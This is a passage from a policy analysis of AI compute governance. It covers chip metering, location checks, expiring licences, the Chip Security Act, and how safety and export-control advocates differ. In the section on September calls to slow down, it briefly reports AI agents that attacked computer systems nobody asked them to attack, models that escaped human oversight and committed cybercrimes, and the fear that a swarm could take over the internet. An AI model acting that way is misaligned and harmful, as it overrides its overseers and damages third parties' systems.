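Metering is a narrower task. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, memory use and communication with other chips. A regulator could use them for cooperative companies, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and software can get at them through the firmware. James Petrie has designed something more robust, which Ansari describes in detail. The designer would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each holding an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Each block needs about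 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up

10,000 × 40,000 = 4 × 10⁸ transistors,

or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once the block also has to resist attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage.

An allowance of 10²¹ FLOP would last an H100 about 29 days at 40% of its peak speed. But a thousand chips with that allowance could together complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the halt that Scher and colleagues propose. Each chip's meter would show the same reading if the chips were doing unrelated small jobs, so a regulator enforcing a training threshold also has to know which chips are working together.

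### Limits on linking chips

One proposed control is to encrypt the connections between chips, so that only chips with the right keys can exchange data. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that this could confirm the size of a cluster and, if a law required it, limit it. Encryption would also make it harder for a thief to copy a model's weights as they pass between machines.

A stricter version would let chips communicate at full speed inside an approved group, or "pod", and only slowly with anything outside it. Aarne, Fist and Withers discuss a limit of one gigabyte per second, an idea that began with a BIS request for comment. If each parameter's update takes two bytes, a full set of updates for a model with 70 billion parameters is 140 gigabytes, which would take 140 seconds to send to another pod at that speed. Conventional training exchanges updates at every step, so the chips would spend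 most of their time waiting.

Newer methods need far fewer exchanges. INTELLECT-1, a model trained on computers spread across continents, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A 140-second transfer would take up about 6% of that interval. The largest models trained this way had about 10 billion parameters when Ansari wrote, and it is unclear whether the methods can keep up with frontier models. But chip designers would need years to add a speed limit, and developers would be improving these methods during that time.

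### Licences that expire

Meters and speed limits do little unless exceeding them has consequences. Under an operating licence, the chip works at full speed only while it holds a valid certificate signed by the licensing authority. The authority can restrict the chip by not renewing the licence, without having to send a shutdown command.

In one scheme that Ansari takes from the research organisation RAND, a GPU without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already does something similar by selling processors with features that customers pay to unlock. In the largest clusters, 1% may still leave too much computing power. A hundred thousand H100s at 1% of their speed do as much work as a thousand at full speed. On the assumptions Scher and colleagues use for a cheating developer, that could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. Petrie's security blocks would instead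 disable the chip. Each block controls a piece of essential circuitry and introduces faults once its allowance runs out.

Petrie and colleagues (2025) would combine all these functions in a single device, a "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee" or FlexHEG. Ansari explains that a second processor would sit next to the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure and monitor every instruction and all data going in or out. It could count operations without double-counting, record fingerprints of the training data, check location and enforce licences. It could also help show what the chip had not been used for, such as a particular kind of training. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and could blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently.

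FlexHEG is attractive because governments could change the rules without replacing the hardware. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and say that strong physical protection could take several years. They recommend open-source designs for the second processor, so that anyone can inspect its logic. Nobody has yet published figures on how much the second processor would slow down the AI chip by checking all its traffic.

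### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy covers twenty mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. It includes measures outside the chip, such as power monitoring and export controls. Ansari rates each as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), in need of research and development, or speculative. The ratings come from one author's reading of public documents, and chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further ahead than those documents suggest.

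| Mechanism in the chip | What it would do | Readiness according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|
| Timed location check | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software; research needed for strong tamper resistance |
| Attestation | Prove a claim about the work a chip did | Near-term using commercial features; research needed to withstand a hostile state |
| Metering | Count a chip's operations | Research needed |
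| Limits on linking | Keep chips from forming large clusters | Speculative |
| Expiring licence or off-switch | Slow or stop an unauthorised chip | Research needed; remote shutdown speculative politically |

The security a mechanism needs depends on who is trying to defeat it. Ansari's threat model has three tiers of attacker. Companies that want to avoid fees or paperwork will mostly attack the software, and signed firmware can stop many of these attacks. Well-funded criminal or private groups can also afford equipment to analyse or disturb the chip itself. States can open chips in specialised laboratories and alter their circuits.

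Altering circuits one chip at a time is impractical for a state that wants to remove the controls from thousands of chips. This assumes that breaking one chip doesn't help with the next, so each chip needs its own keys. Ansari worries more about sabotage in design or manufacturing, which could put the same hidden weakness in every chip of a production run. Ansari wants any tampering by states to leave evidence that inspectors can find later, like a broken seal in a nuclear plant. This is easier to achieve than a chip nobody can break, but it offers weaker protection because it won't stop a state that no longer cares about getting caught.

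Domestic regulators can manage with existing tools. They can order a cloud company to hand over billing records, and software can infer from a cluster's power use and network traffic whether it is training a model. In one set of tests, such software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work, but a regulator with legal powers over the cloud company can often ask further questions.

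Treaty inspectors have no such powers over a foreign government. That government owns or controls the chips, can assign its best engineers to defeat the controls, and will want to keep its models secret. Ansari puts six mechanisms at the core of a multilateral treaty. Two (physical inspection and supply-chain controls) are ready or nearly so, and neither depends on anything inside the chip. The other four (metering, proof of training, FlexHEG verification and off-switches) still need research.

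Ansari cites estimates from Aarne, Fist and Withers of how long controls built into chips would take to develop and roll out. By those estimates, a project that began in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari thinks chip manufacturing might become too dispersed for such controls to be imposed by about 2032 on a pessimistic view, or 2036 on an optimistic one. Unless development begins soon, an agreement on AI will have to rely on inspectors and records instead.

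### The Chip Security Act

Congress has picked the mechanism closest to being ready. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, as Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* reports.

The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Secretary one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered AI chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Within the same year, the department would have to issue a final rule requiring companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm a chip's location or when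 there is evidence of tampering.

Commerce could carry out the Chip Security Act without using any hardware feature, because a "chip security mechanism" doesn't have to be in the chip. Commerce could choose periodic audits at the customer's site, periodic statements from a reliable company that all the chips are accounted for, or location checks using a landmark server. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the work to require ten more staff at BIS and cost $12 million by 2031.

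The act would also give Commerce two years to assess stronger mechanisms and another two in which it could require them. If the act became law in December 2026, basic mechanisms would be due by December 2027 and stronger ones might not arrive until December 2030. Rehman, who supports a pause, considers this far too slow and blames industry pressure, since the original bill set a limit of 180 days for the basic mechanisms. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, which gives an owner time to move chips before the auditors come. The record of where each exported chip is and who uses it is optional, though Rehman thinks it could later help to verify a treaty.

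Huizenga offered a softer version for the House defence bill in June. Under Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, Commerce would first study the options and report within 210 days, and the requirements would have to follow the report's recommendations. The final rule "may" include the duty to report failures, which the committee's text had made compulsory. The Secretary could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and certain other conditions were met. The study could also recommend looser export controls for countries whose chips carry the mechanisms, so buyers might benefit from them.

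On 3 December, during talks on the final defence bill, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Three days earlier, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, had said the defence bill should include restrictions to keep advanced technology from China.

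### Is location checking untested?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor and former particle physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review interview with Foster, adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

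Nvidia's conduct is better evidence than a recollection of private talks. On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive was due to testify to the Senate, the company said it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to verify the location of their chips. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that they will have to use Fleet Intelligence, a free Nvidia tool that already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The tool judges whether chips are at authorised sites partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), so it relies on the same physics as the landmark servers. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) says the tool's records will support audits by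 BIS.

After this announcement, it is hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, though calling them untested is still partly fair. The existing users of Fleet Intelligence installed it voluntarily to look after their own equipment, which a smuggler would not do. Nvidia has not said when the new requirement will start. The 100,000 GPUs are about 0.5% of the world's frontier AI chips by Epoch AI's count, even if all of them qualify as frontier chips. Location checks catch smugglers mainly when nearly every honest owner takes part, because a chip that never reports then stands out. The best argument for a legal requirement is that one company's rule for one class of customers can't achieve that level of participation.

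Customers may not mind much. Martin quotes a sales executive at an American company with a base in Malaysia, who worries about another layer of compliance but would gladly install the tool if it helped customers get approval to buy GPUs. O'Gara and colleagues had predicted this incentive. Reliable location reports could let honest buyers in third countries prove they still have their chips, which could spare those countries broader export controls.

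### Backdoors, surveillance and remote shutdown

Nvidia summarizes its objection to built-in controls as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Any function that lets an outsider query or command a chip gives attackers another place to look for a flaw, and a flaw in a popular chip could expose hospitals, banks and armies at once. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the act explicitly forbids all three. This overstates the text, which limits what the act compels rather than banning features outright. Huizenga's June version provides that nothing in it should be read as directing Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing (which would disable a chip outside a permitted area), or anything that meaningfully weakens a chip's cybersecurity. It also doesn't direct Commerce to require physical hardware changes for location checks.

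Still, the security objection is weak against a timed location check on a chip that already has the necessary key and firmware, because the server can estimate the chip's location but can't change anything on the chip. The objection is much stronger against licences. Anyone who holds or steals the signing key for a licensing scheme can stop every chip that depends on the scheme. If the scheme's encryption became unsafe, owners might have to replace the hardware, because circuits can't be rewritten the way software can.

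Surveillance is a separate worry, and it grows with the amount a mechanism reveals. A location accurate to 32 km reveals little about the owner of a large data centre, but a government with a full record of workloads could learn which companies are close to a new product, or which research groups to shut down. Attestation would help by releasing only the answer to an agreed question. Ansari still sees an unavoidable trade-off between privacy and certainty, because inspectors can rule out less when they have less information. O’Gara and colleagues want controls to apply only to frontier developers, and note that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Rules on those chips would not affect phones, cars or home computers.

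Remote shutdown raises a political problem that better engineering can't solve. American companies design most AI chips, so an American licensing authority would be able to shut down other countries' data centres. Few governments would accept that, least of all China's. Even the IAEA has never had the power to turn off a member's reactors. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring approval of a licence from all or most of a chosen group of governments, so that no single country controls it. But if approval must be unanimous, one government can halt everyone's computing by withholding it, and if a majority is enough, the majority can shut down a minority's chips. No prototype of such a scheme exists, and its designers have not settled what should happen when a government fails to respond.

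Foster nevertheless intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that is stricter than the Chip Security Act. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster wanted a law that would both track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up, but the Chip Security Act included only the tracking.

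Even a strict law would not cover many chips already in use. A circuit can't be added to an H100 that left the factory in 2023. A firmware update can add location checks to such a chip, but only if the owner installs it, and the owner of a smuggled chip has good reason not to. The Chip Security Act applies when a company exports or transfers a chip, so it would not reach chips that are already abroad and stay where they are. Huizenga's version also exempts chips inside the United States. That exemption suits a law against smuggling, but it would make the law useless for showing China that American companies had stopped training.

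## Who has actually backed which measures

Some of the groups most worried about losing control of AI have endorsed the Chip Security Act, although it would be of limited use in verifying a halt. Comparing supporters' stated reasons for backing this and other measures is one way to test how much they agree on.

### The same bill, for nearly the same reasons

The bill's sponsors in Congress want to stop chip smuggling. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, called the bill urgent because China would do whatever it took to catch up. In *Krishnamoorthi, Foster, Huizenga, Moolenaar Introduce Bill to Stop Smuggling* (2025), the committee's Democrats added that smuggled chips were powering AI projects under Chinese state control.

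FDD Action, a group that lobbies for a tougher American foreign policy, makes a fuller case in *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026). It describes a "global AI arms race" with the Chinese Communist Party and cites a report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months. It also cites Chris McGuire, a former US official, who estimates that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and expects them to be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. If McGuire is right, China will find it increasingly hard to replace each smuggled chip with one of its own.

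Other supporters hope the bill will increase legal exports. Senator Cotton argued in *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* (2025) that better chip security would let the United States keep expanding access to its technology. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the bill essential to spreading American AI technology "aggressively" around the world without helping adversaries.

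The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also focuses on smuggling in its endorsement. It says that 140,000 advanced chips reached China in 2024, and that such chips have powered missile simulations for the Chinese military and surveillance of Uyghurs. In *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, the fund adds that America leads China because it has more and better chips, and that location checks would allow American companies to export more of them. Neither text mentions losing control of AI, although the fund is the advocacy arm of a research group that organised a 2023 statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority.

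The Action Fund's focus on China also departs from *Superintelligence Strategy*, which the fund had used as the basis for its advice on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Hendrycks, the founder of the Center for AI Safety, wrote that paper with Schmidt and Wang, mainly with terrorists and rogue states in mind.

The Action Fund and FDD Action may still want different things. A group that needs votes from Republican committee chairs has good reason to use arguments they already accept. In its general policy platform, the Action Fund wants countries to coordinate on the chip supply chain partly to "enable verification", an aim it left out of its case for the bill. Rehman, who supports a pause, was more open about the bill's possible use in verifying a treaty.

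### What pause advocates ask for

MIRI wants chip tracking because it wants a halt. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that authorities can't inspect hardware or shut it down unless they know where it is.

MIRI, too, adjusts its case to its audience. Its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* discussed the need to maintain American technological leadership, alongside coordinating with China and restricting the spread of dangerous AI. MIRI told officials that, whatever their views on extinction risk, its recommendations would strengthen American AI governance. Later in 2025, Scher and three colleagues, all at MIRI, published the draft halt agreement and acknowledged that the United States would lose its lead under it.

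The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) include a moratorium on systems that might escape human control and a compulsory off-switch for all advanced AI. FLI also employs James Petrie, the FlexHEG designer, as a compute security specialist. He told AI Frontiers, in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that the secret key on an Nvidia chip is very small and hard to remove, which makes location reports harder to fake.

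The two safety groups appear to disagree about off-switches, and a legislator who asked them about remote shutdown would get different answers. When Nvidia said it wanted no kill switches in its chips, the Action Fund replied, "Neither do we." The positions may still be compatible, since a developer can build an off-switch into an AI system without putting one in the chip.

### Export controls in a bill to ban superintelligence

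On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which is closer to the pause program than anything else before Congress. According to their summary, the bill would ban developing or deploying AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause other advanced development until a new federal agency had set rules and begun reviewing models. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

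Sanders and Casar define the systems they would ban by capability, and their summary contains no compute threshold, chip registry or hardware control. Chips come in only through foreign policy, under which the United States would pursue international agreements, coordination with allies, and "policies such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

Export controls have supporters among advocates of a pause, conditional scaling and a national lead. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS, 2025), a think tank, warned that earlier controls had been too weak and had left American leadership under threat. Amodei's reason fits conditional scaling better. He wrote in a June 2026 essay that many safety advocates, Anthropic included, had backed chip controls and transparency laws to keep options open for a faster response later. Sanders and Casar would combine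 the controls with a ban at home, which would leave no American lead in superintelligence to protect.

The bill also divided people who agree about the danger. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He had earlier called for an enforceable and verifiable deal between Trump and Xi. On the day of the launch, Ro Khanna similarly asked for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards. Khanna is the senior Democrat on the House China committee, which is best known for trying to keep chips from China.

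### A safety letter that leaves out chips

On 16 September, a week before the launch, twenty organisations and five individuals sent the Senate their minimum demands for a federal AI law. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published the letter. The signatories included FLI, the Action Fund, the Alliance for Secure AI and Malo Bourgon of MIRI.

The signers want binding government safety standards and compulsory independent audits of advanced models, and they ask Congress to leave states free to go further. They cite the incidents that summer in which AI models escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. They do not ask for a compute threshold, chip tracking, customer checks or hardware controls.

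That doesn't mean the signers oppose such measures. ARI has separately welcomed bills to restrict sales of chip-making equipment and to reward people who report chip smuggling. Although it asks the Senate to restrain AI companies, it also supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones but was dropped from the 2025 defence bill. MacKenzie, writing for ARI, quotes its president, Brad Carson, presenting the measure as a way for American labs to develop the best AI.

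The letter may omit chip exports because its coalition is so broad. Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies also signed, and a minimum that satisfied all of them was unlikely to include chip exports. The omission also fits the letter's subject, since a domestic safety law can work without tracking every exported chip. Such a law would be harder to apply without a threshold for deciding which models need an audit. The letter doesn't specify one, but California and New York, whose laws the signers' third demand would help to protect, both use 10²⁶ FLOP.

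Safety advocates evidently regard audits and binding standards as essential. Many also support chip measures, usually in separate campaigns and with different arguments.

### The September calls to slow down

The heads of the leading AI companies made a similar distinction between audits and chips that month. The idea of slowing down had been spreading among their employees since the summer. In July, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

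On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the time had come to pace frontier AI development, because AI was advancing much faster by helping to build its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

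Amodei's plan has three steps and does not call for a halt to training. First, evaluators from outside organisations such as METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, would have employee-like access to each frontier company. Next, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way. The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as possible.

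Amodei calls the embedded evaluators the key step toward verifying any promise to slow down. This fits the priorities in METR's *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025), which puts information security and internal controls at the leading developers first, followed by formal standards for measuring what AI systems can do. An evaluator with a company badge and laptop can see much that a chip count can't reveal, such as how the company trains its models and whether it follows its own safety rules. But this works only where a company or government lets the evaluator in, and China has not offered to.

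Amodei's chip proposals mainly aimed to deny China access to computing power. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead.

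Amodei outlined several possible agreements with China, in order of difficulty. The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and the hardest would set a speed limit on AI that improves itself. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes him comparing the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. His plan still lacks a way to verify the limit, because nobody can measure self-improvement from outside the way each superpower could count the other's missiles.

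Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the call the same day and promised to match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, he asked for international standards, fast incident reports and secure channels for sharing them (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). None of those requests involves controlling hardware, and OpenAI belongs to one of the industry groups that lobbied that month against compulsory location checks. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new models in the week after their first calls to slow down.

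In November, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026), partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". His five principles for American legislation cover risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and the overall pace of frontier development.

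### Opponents with the same aims

Groups that want to preserve American AI leadership disagree about the Chip Security Act. Seven trade associations, including the Semiconductor Industry Association and CCIA, asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill, warning against imposing untested technology on industries "key to America's global AI and technology leadership". FDD Action had endorsed the bill as a way to protect that leadership.

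The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), another trade group, argues in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that a government mandate would push customers towards other countries' chips. It concedes that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where their chips are. ITI's members sell these products and so have an obvious interest in fewer rules, but some groups that don't sell chips also worry about market share. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, a post from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, opposed that act on similar grounds. It said the act would restrict even older chips that pose no threat to national security. CSIS wanted American chip sellers to stay strong, while ARI was concerned with the American companies that buy chips.

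By November, Congress had largely sided with supporters of tighter controls. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reported that Republican senators were joining Democrats, possibly in large enough numbers to override a veto.

Critics on the safety side tend to object to the rivalry behind export controls more than to the controls themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI safety closely, agrees with Amodei about the controls but doubts, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, that an "aggressively adversarial" framing leads to good outcomes. Tegmark's case against the entente strategy is also an argument against racing. The Toda Peace Institute argues that a coalition of democracies is too narrow for risks on the scale Amodei describes, and wants the UN General Assembly to begin work on verifying frontier AI. Each of these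 views is compatible with wanting fewer chips to reach China.

### Experts and co-authors

Surveys provide less evidence of support for chip measures than these endorsements do. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues sent 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society a list of 50 safety practices, and 51 replied. Of the respondents, 98% agreed at least somewhat that companies should assess a model's risks before deployment, test it for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit it. The safety coalition demanded similar measures in 2026. But the questions concerned how AI companies should behave, so the results can't be taken as support for export controls or an international chip registry.

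Co-authorship is better evidence that a working group spans the programs. The founding paper by Sastry and colleagues had nineteen authors, several of whom went on to work on different uses of compute. Robert Trager co-wrote the Oxford report on verifying international agreements, to which Scher of MIRI also contributed. Lennart Heim wrote on thresholds for safety duties and, with Janet Egan and Tim Fist, on cloud companies as intermediaries for regulators. Fist also worked with Onni Aarne and Caleb Withers on chips that could prove claims about a training run, and with Erich Grunewald on the scale of chip smuggling into China.

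Lobbyists use this group's numbers. The Action Fund's figure for smuggled chips matches Grunewald and Fist's median estimate, and its figures for the American and Chinese shares of AI supercomputing match those of Konstantin Pilz, another of the nineteen. The fund repeats these figures but omits the researchers' stated uncertainty.

Collaboration has been easiest on how the tools work. The nineteen authors were divided on the tools' purpose, and MIRI drafted its halt agreement alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* is a partial exception, since a safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the head of the data company Scale AI wrote it together and agreed on a purpose. Girish Sastry, the founding paper's first author, signed the September letter to the Senate, which requested binding standards and audits but nothing on compute.

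## Where the three aims need different designs

A lobbyist can leave the purpose of a chip registry vague, but its designers must decide which chips it covers and who can see its records. The right choices depend on whether the registry is meant to verify a halt, trigger safety duties or keep chips from a rival.

| Tool | To verify a halt, it must | To trigger safety duties, it must | To deny chips to rivals, it must |
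|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Cap training for every party, with a margin below dangerous models | Pick out developers who owe tests, before training ends | Set the size of sale or rental that needs a licence |
| Chip tracking | Account for every large cluster on both sides | Show which companies run enough chips to owe a duty | Show that exported chips have not reached a barred buyer |
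| Know-your-customer checks | Reveal anyone assembling a forbidden run from rented chips | Identify the developer and the rough size of its run | Trace the customer's ultimate parent company and its country |
| Hardware-enabled mechanism | Prove to a rival what a chip has and has not computed | Confirm a developer's reported figures without exposing its secrets | Report where a chip is, and perhaps stop it working there |

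### Whom the rules bind

A halt has to bind everyone who could break it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues therefore gives the United States and China the same duties and the same veto. But other countries would start without a seat on the Executive Council and could hardly buy AI chips unless they joined the agreement. Ansari notes that proposals for compute governance already face resistance from countries worried about "AI protectionism" and American dominance.

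Safety duties apply to large developers of any nationality within a regulator's jurisdiction. Export controls apply only to rivals and their suppliers, because restricting American developers equally would not preserve a US lead.

The United States could combine the approaches by capping AI training at home while blocking chip exports to China. That still wouldn't be a mutual halt, because Congress could repeal the cap and leave the export controls in place.

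### Who may read the records

A rival could use the register in the draft agreement to identify which buildings to attack. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a credible threat to disable the chips discourages cheating. Advocates of a US lead would hesitate to give China such a list.

A domestic regulator mostly needs to know who is training a model and on what scale, so it can avoid the problem by keeping its records confidential. Export-control officers also have good reason to keep their records private, because smugglers could use them to learn which routes the authorities are watching.

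As a compromise, the draft would allow more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Inspectors could also rely on location checks built into the chips, an option Scher and Thiergart discuss, but they could not then count the chips in a building.

### How high the lines sit, and which way they move

Expressed in H100s, the existing and proposed limits on the size of a cluster are far apart. The draft halt would require monitoring above 16 chips. The November 2026 export rule applies to data centres that provide covered Chinese companies with the equivalent of about 760. The revoked Executive Order 14110 required owners to report clusters faster than 10²⁰ operations per second, which at an H100's peak 16-bit speed means

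10²⁰ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 chips.

The halt's limit of 16 chips is nearly 50 times lower than the export rule's and about 6,300 times lower than the order's limit of 101,000. Treaty inspectors are looking for violators who are hiding, while a domestic regulator mainly wants reports from a few large companies. Applying the 16-chip limit to both would overwhelm the regulator with reports from universities and small firms, and a limit of 101,000 would be useless for verifying a halt.

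The limits also need to move in different directions. Limits for a halt have to fall as training methods improve, unless governments can stop the improvement. Regulators who want to examine only the leading models have to raise theirs. Limits for denial tend to follow the best American chips. BIS now considers sales of the H200 to China case by case, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are one generation ahead. If the pattern continues, Blackwell chips will also become old enough to sell to China.

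The competitiveness waiver in Huizenga's June version of the Chip Security Act shows how far the aims can diverge. The Commerce Secretary could waive the requirements only after finding that they burdened American competitiveness, that they conflicted with national security interests, and that other export powers could not deal with the volume of foreign chips outside the rules. The requirements might therefore lapse just as Chinese chips became plentiful, which is when governments would most need tracking to verify a halt.

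The draft halt has a faster procedure for tightening its limits. The head of its technical body could change them at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

### Who holds the keys

The draft halt mentions remote shutdown of chips as one possible tool for the Executive Council. Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each veto the shutdown of their own chips. The Council could use the tool against a smaller country, but hardly against either of the two governments whose cheating would matter most.

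An expiring licence that both Washington and Beijing had to sign would work against cheating by either government, because the chips would stop unless both renewed it.

If the aim is denial, one government would want to hold the only key so that it could withhold the licence from any chip that reached a barred country. A domestic regulator doesn't need a key in the chip, because it can order a cloud company to suspend a customer.

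### What would end the restriction

Scher and colleagues would lift their proposed halt once the danger had passed. They suggest several possible conditions: years of demonstrated success in alignment research, wide agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Under conditional scaling, a developer can satisfy the rules for each model by passing tests and putting safeguards in place.

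Export controls have no comparable condition for ending them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. China could not shorten that period by adopting safety rules.

An American government's aim limits what it can achieve with the controls in negotiations. If it wanted a halt, it could offer to lift them in return for inspections, which is roughly the exchange in the draft agreement. But a government that mainly wanted to stay ahead would, by lifting them, give up the advantage they were meant to protect.

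### From a smuggling registry to proof of a halt

Under Huizenga's text, the record of exported chips would be optional, and the Commerce Department could require companies involved in designing, making, selling or guarding the chips to supply the information for it. Suppose that Congress makes the record compulsory, as Rehman wants, that every exporter complies and that the record contains no mistakes.

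The record would still leave out the chips in the United States, which are the ones China would most need to see. A complete account for any type of chip has to satisfy

chips made = chips abroad + chips at home + chips destroyed.

The export registry lists only the chips that are abroad. If factories had made two million chips, the registry listed 600,000 abroad and inspectors had certified the destruction of 50,000, 1.35 million would be somewhere in the United States. To locate them, the registry would have to cover domestic data centres, including chips bought before the law took effect. It would also need production figures from the factories so that China could check the total.

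A harder problem is that enforcing export controls and verifying a halt involve different suspects. When American officials look for smuggled chips, they trust their own records and suspect the buyer. When China checks a halt, it suspects the American government and perhaps also Nvidia, which puts the secret keys into its chips. A location report from an American server would therefore prove little to Beijing. Chinese officials would need servers they trusted near the American sites, assurance that nobody had copied the keys, and permission to go inside and count the chips. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could immediately begin using low-tech methods by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none left.

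China would then know where the chips were but not what they were doing. Scher and Thiergart propose a form of accounting in which a data centre records its chips' work, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the operator shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The margin is small. On the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use for a cheating developer, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 281,000 H100-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for

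1 − (281,000 ÷ 72,000,000) ≈ 99.6%

of them. They would also have to prevent small unexplained amounts from adding up over several months or sites.

The American government would want the same evidence from China, but its own registry would contain nothing about Huawei's chips. Each side would therefore have to keep a registry that the other could check.

A domestic regulator would gain less from the export registry. California's frontier developers can train on chips that never leave the United States. European officials might find the chips in their countries listed, but the records would belong to the US Commerce Department. If the listed user was a cloud company, the officials would still have to find out which customer was renting the chips, how much computation its training run had used and what the resulting model could do. A European developer could also rent chips in Virginia and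 not appear in the registry.

### Preparing for a treaty or provoking a rival

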